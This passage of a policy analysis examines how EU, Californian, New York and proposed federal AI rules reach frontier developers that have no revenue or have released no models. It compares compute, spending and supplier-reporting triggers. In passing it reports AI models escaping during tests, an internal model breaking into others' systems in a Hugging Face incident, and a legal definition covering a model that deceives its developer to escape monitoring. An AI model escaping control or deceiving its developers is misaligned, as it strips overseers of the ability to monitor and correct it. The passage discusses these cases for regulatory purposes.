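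The official's argument is hard to reconcile with the wording, because a developer whose model escapes has not made it available to anyone. The Commission's argument about a model's whole life is stronger if the developer later releases the model, since the release would bring its earlier history under the rules, but much weaker if the developer never releases it.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) suggests another route, through the Act's rules for systems. The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which combines a model with the software and permissions it needs to do things. The rules for systems apply when a developer puts one into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, treats a model as being on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that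 system into service. Companies rarely use a model on its own, so on this reading much of their internal use would fall under the Act.

However, the same recital leaves out models used in purely internal processes, unless they are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. Pistillo considers the question open. He also argues that the exemption for scientific research is narrow, because the Act treats research aimed at a product differently. An internal model that only proves theorems might qualify as scientific, while one that helps build the next commercial model probably would not.

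Pistillo's reading would apply more easily to OpenAI than to SSI. OpenAI's staff in Europe may use its internal models, whereas SSI could keep its systems and everything they produce out of the EU.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. The Commission may treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment. Whatever it decides about testing, it can restrict or recall the other models both companies have on the European market.

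It has no such power over a company that has released nothing, and the maximum fine is also tied to revenue, at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, which was taking in $10 billion a quarter in the autumn of 2026, 3 per cent of annual turnover would be about $1.2 billion. A company without revenue risks at most €15 million, about 0.2 per cent of what SSI has raised.

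### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to developers even before they release a model. Both laws define a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. DLA Piper (2025) notes that this threshold is ten times the European one and the same as the one in a since-rescinded executive order from President Biden.

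A frontier developer counts as *large* only if it and its affiliates together had "annual gross revenues in excess of five hundred million dollars" in the previous calendar year. The Californian law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) gives the two groups different duties. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish some basic facts about any model it releases. Only large ones must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of how they assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally.

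The fines also apply only to large frontier developers, both in California and in the text published by the New York State Senate. If SSI had trained a big enough model and lost control of it in a way that injured someone, it would have to report this, but it would face no fine under either law for failing to do so. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not count as a critical safety incident, because the definition mostly requires death, injury or enormous damage, although it also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

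New York's original bill would have reached a company like SSI more fully. It applied to anyone who had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Legislators then replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

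### Five developers

The table applies these triggers to five kinds of developer. It assumes that each has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Developer | EU: release on the market | California and New York: training above 10²⁶ operations | California and New York: revenue above $500 million as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large commercial company | Applies | Applies | Applies |
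| Well-funded company without revenue | Does not apply before release | Applies, but without fines | Does not apply |
| Patron-funded laboratory abroad | Applies only if it releases a model in the EU | Doubtful, and hard to enforce | Only if the patron controls the laboratory and has enough revenue |
| State programme | Does not apply to purely military or security use | Does not apply | Does not apply |
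| Unreleased model inside a commercial company | Disputed | Applies | Applies, including to internal use |

A laboratory that sells nothing can still fall into the group with the most duties if a patron with enough revenue controls it, because both American laws add up the revenue of everyone under common control. Google's revenue therefore counts for Google DeepMind, and a hedge fund's could count for a laboratory it controls. Nvidia's revenue does not count for SSI unless Nvidia controls SSI. New York's law covers a foreign laboratory's models only if they are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Enforcement is the more practical difficulty, because neither New York nor California could easily inspect or fine a laboratory with no staff or property in the United States.

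State programmes can fall outside these laws. New York's definition of a "person" covers only nongovernmental bodies. California's law does not count lawful activity of the federal government as a catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The European law can apply to a public authority that releases a model, but not to AI that serves only military, defence or national security purposes.

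American state law covers unreleased models more clearly than European law does, even though people often regard it as the lighter of the two. However, California's SB 53 mostly requires companies to document and report things, and it doesn't let the state stop a company from using a model internally.

### The federal bills

Several proposals in Congress during 2026 would have changed this. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years. The draft would also require audits twice a year of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). All four are well-known companies that sell products.

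Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with requirements that depend on the developer's size. The requirements include risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The effect on a company like SSI depends on how the bill defines size, because SSI is tiny by revenue and staff but large by money raised. The bill is also meant to replace state rules with a national standard, so a narrow definition of size could remove even the few duties that California now places on developers without revenue.

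According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were working in September on a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. The power to block releases would have no effect on a laboratory that doesn't release its models. But lawmakers could apply a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, to anyone whose model might hurt other people, with or without customers.

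### Counting operations

The simplest fix would be to drop the revenue test and give every developer above a compute threshold the same duties. Regulators would need to know only how many operations a training run used, which the developer has to calculate anyway.

This would cost small researchers very little, because training runs of this size are so expensive. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what a good AI chip of 2023 managed in practice. Then 10²⁶ operations take:

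10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) = about 69 million chip-hours

Reaching the threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Hardly any university group could spend that on one model, although the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cost only $14 million to reach. SSI could easily pass either threshold. FutureSearch expects it to have 0.29 gigawatts by the end of 2028, which would run around 200,000 such chips, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in two weeks.

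A compute threshold would miss a developer that found a much more efficient method, as SSI and the other new laboratories hope to do. A major advance can take little compute; AlexNet needed only two graphics cards. Even ordinary progress weakens a fixed threshold. If better methods keep halving the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations now will take 10²⁵ in about 27 months. Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold, but as computing got cheaper, more and more harmless projects would exceed it.

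Still, someone who discovers an efficient method on a few machines will probably want to use it on many. A compute threshold would miss the discovery but catch the larger training run that followed.

### Regulating by research budget

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating AI developers instead of individual models. Their *entity-based regulation* would apply to the largest developers, which could be identified by their spending on AI research and development. Many of the risks come from how a company behaves, including how it guards its models and uses them internally, so rules for individual models can miss them.

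A spending test works for developers without revenue because they still have to pay for staff and computers. It would also cover unreleased models, since the rules would apply to everything the organisation does. At an illustrative threshold of $1 billion a year, no university department would qualify. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, which have each raised about that much in total, would qualify only if they spent nearly all of it in a single year.

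Regulators would need reliable accounts, and research spending is harder to define than revenue. DeepSeek's published training cost, for example, covered only the final run. A company could also describe research as product development, or have a partner own its computers. Spending also measures what a developer puts in, so a wasteful laboratory would face heavier rules than an efficient one with a better model. A rule that applied to developers above either a spending or a compute limit would therefore be harder to escape than one based on a single measure.

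### Asking the suppliers

Few developers own everything they need. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and a chip maker knows who placed its largest orders. If the law required these suppliers to report very large customers, regulators could learn about a secretive laboratory without relying on its honesty. The American government proposed a similar rule in 2024 that would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers training large models.

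A computing supplier can calculate the most computing a developer could have done, but usually can't tell what the developer used it for. Most big developers use part of their capacity to answer customers' questions, so the supplier can't infer much about training from the total. A laboratory with no customers doesn't use its machines this way, so the supplier's estimate is more informative there, where other signs are missing.

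Supplier reports would miss a patron who bought chips years ago, a government with its own data centres, and anyone supplied from a country that did not take part. A developer could also split its orders among several suppliers, so someone would have to combine the reports. Small researchers would not be affected if reporting were required only for thousands of chips or more. But the threshold might be set lower, and many cloud customers would then have to identify themselves and explain their work.

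Suppliers also have a reason to ignore suspicious activity by a developer. Nvidia, for example, has invested in SSI and sells it computers, so Nvidia would lose business if a regulator stopped SSI from using them. A legal duty to report such activity would work better than a request.

### Investors, patrons and insurers

A developer that sells nothing usually answers to whoever funds it. An investor that sees a laboratory's research before investing, as Nvidia did at SSI, could also demand an outside safety test. Governments could do the same. Britain's Sovereign AI fund, for example, could make access for government testers a condition of its next investment.

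But investors mainly want to protect their money, and they can't lose more than they put in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory has $8 billion and a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the owners' expected loss is at most 1 per cent of $8 billion, or $80 million. A $200 million precaution that removed the danger would be well worth it for society but not for the owners.

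Compulsory insurance could narrow that gap, because insurers would charge careless laboratories more. But insurers would have few past accidents from which to estimate the risk, and they would also need to know who is liable. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for European rules on liability after the withdrawal of a proposed AI liability directive. Gori points out that under the EU's existing product liability law, a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. A developer whose model escaped during a test could try that defence.

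None of this would reach a state, or a rich patron who needs neither investors nor insurance. A blanket requirement to insure could be hard on small-scale researchers, since insurers may charge high premiums when they know little about the risk. The requirement would make more sense if it applied only above a compute or spending threshold.

### People on the inside

Employees may know about a dangerous model long before any regulator does. California's whistleblower protection applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. A developer may not punish a protected employee for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.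 The court can also award the employee's legal costs. Unlike its fines, these remedies give the law some force against a company like SSI.

The protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". At a company as small as SSI, few would fit that description, and their managers could probably guess which of them had spoken up. Only large frontier developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The part of New York's law that deals with frontier models has no equivalent protection for employees.

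Whistleblower protection works without regulators having any information in advance, and a small developer has to do little more than give its staff a written notice. It will not help with a laboratory in a country that punishes disclosure, or with a classified programme. Staff at a start-up may also own shares that would lose value if they spoke up.

### Agreements between states

A state programme is the only kind of developer that none of these measures reaches well. Other branches of the same government may be able to supervise it, but secrecy makes that difficult, as it did for Congress during the atomic bomb project. If they can't, pressure has to come from other states.

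Finland and Norway are leading an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries have signed it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU backs the idea while the United States resists international regulation. If the United States stayed out, the body would have no access to the country where OpenAI, Anthropic and SSI are based.

Verification would also require more than monitoring, because inspectors would have to count chips, find undeclared data centres and determine what the machines were doing. Outsiders who spot a large data centre can't easily tell whether it is training a model or serving customers, and governments will not readily let foreign inspectors look at the software. A realistic agreement might therefore cover chips instead of models, by limiting the number at each site or requiring that it be declared. This would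 not burden small researchers, since inspectors would have no reason to visit them.

### Are such rare developers worth the trouble?

Most measured progress in AI comes from companies that existing rules cover. The three companies that have set every record on Epoch AI's index since 2023 all far exceed the revenue threshold. Regulators also have few staff. The EU's unit for evaluating frontier models had 36 when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Time regulators spend on laboratories that have shown no results leaves less for companies whose models have already broken into other people's systems.

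Broad triggers also deter some research. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) points out that academic researchers must first work out whether the European law regulates what they are building. Doctoral students usually don't have the lawyers that a company would use for this. New York exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. California has no such exemption and relies on its high compute threshold. Its legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and that further laws might be necessary if those companies' models became dangerous.

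The objection is persuasive against lowering thresholds for everyone, but a rule can cover SSI without covering a university. Only a handful of developers without large revenues could spend $1 billion a year or train with 10²⁶ operations. A legislature could also require less of them than of OpenAI. They might only have to notify a regulator before a very large training run and report serious incidents, and if they failed to, they would face a fine based on their spending.

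The record of past progress is also less reassuring than it looks, because Epoch can score only the models it can test. A leap in an unreleased model, whether at a secretive laboratory or at OpenAI, would not appear on the index until somebody released the model. It is uncertain how existing law applies to unreleased models. The internal-only model in the Hugging Face incident belonged to one of the most heavily regulated AI developers in the world, so rules for internal use would be worth having even if no company like SSI ever succeeded.

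California already has a way to make this change. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions so that "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced frontier developers". A company with $8 billion and no revenue is well resourced in any ordinary sense. The department must also consider whether outsiders can check who qualifies. That may be the harder test for a spending threshold to meet, because a private company does not have to publish its accounts.
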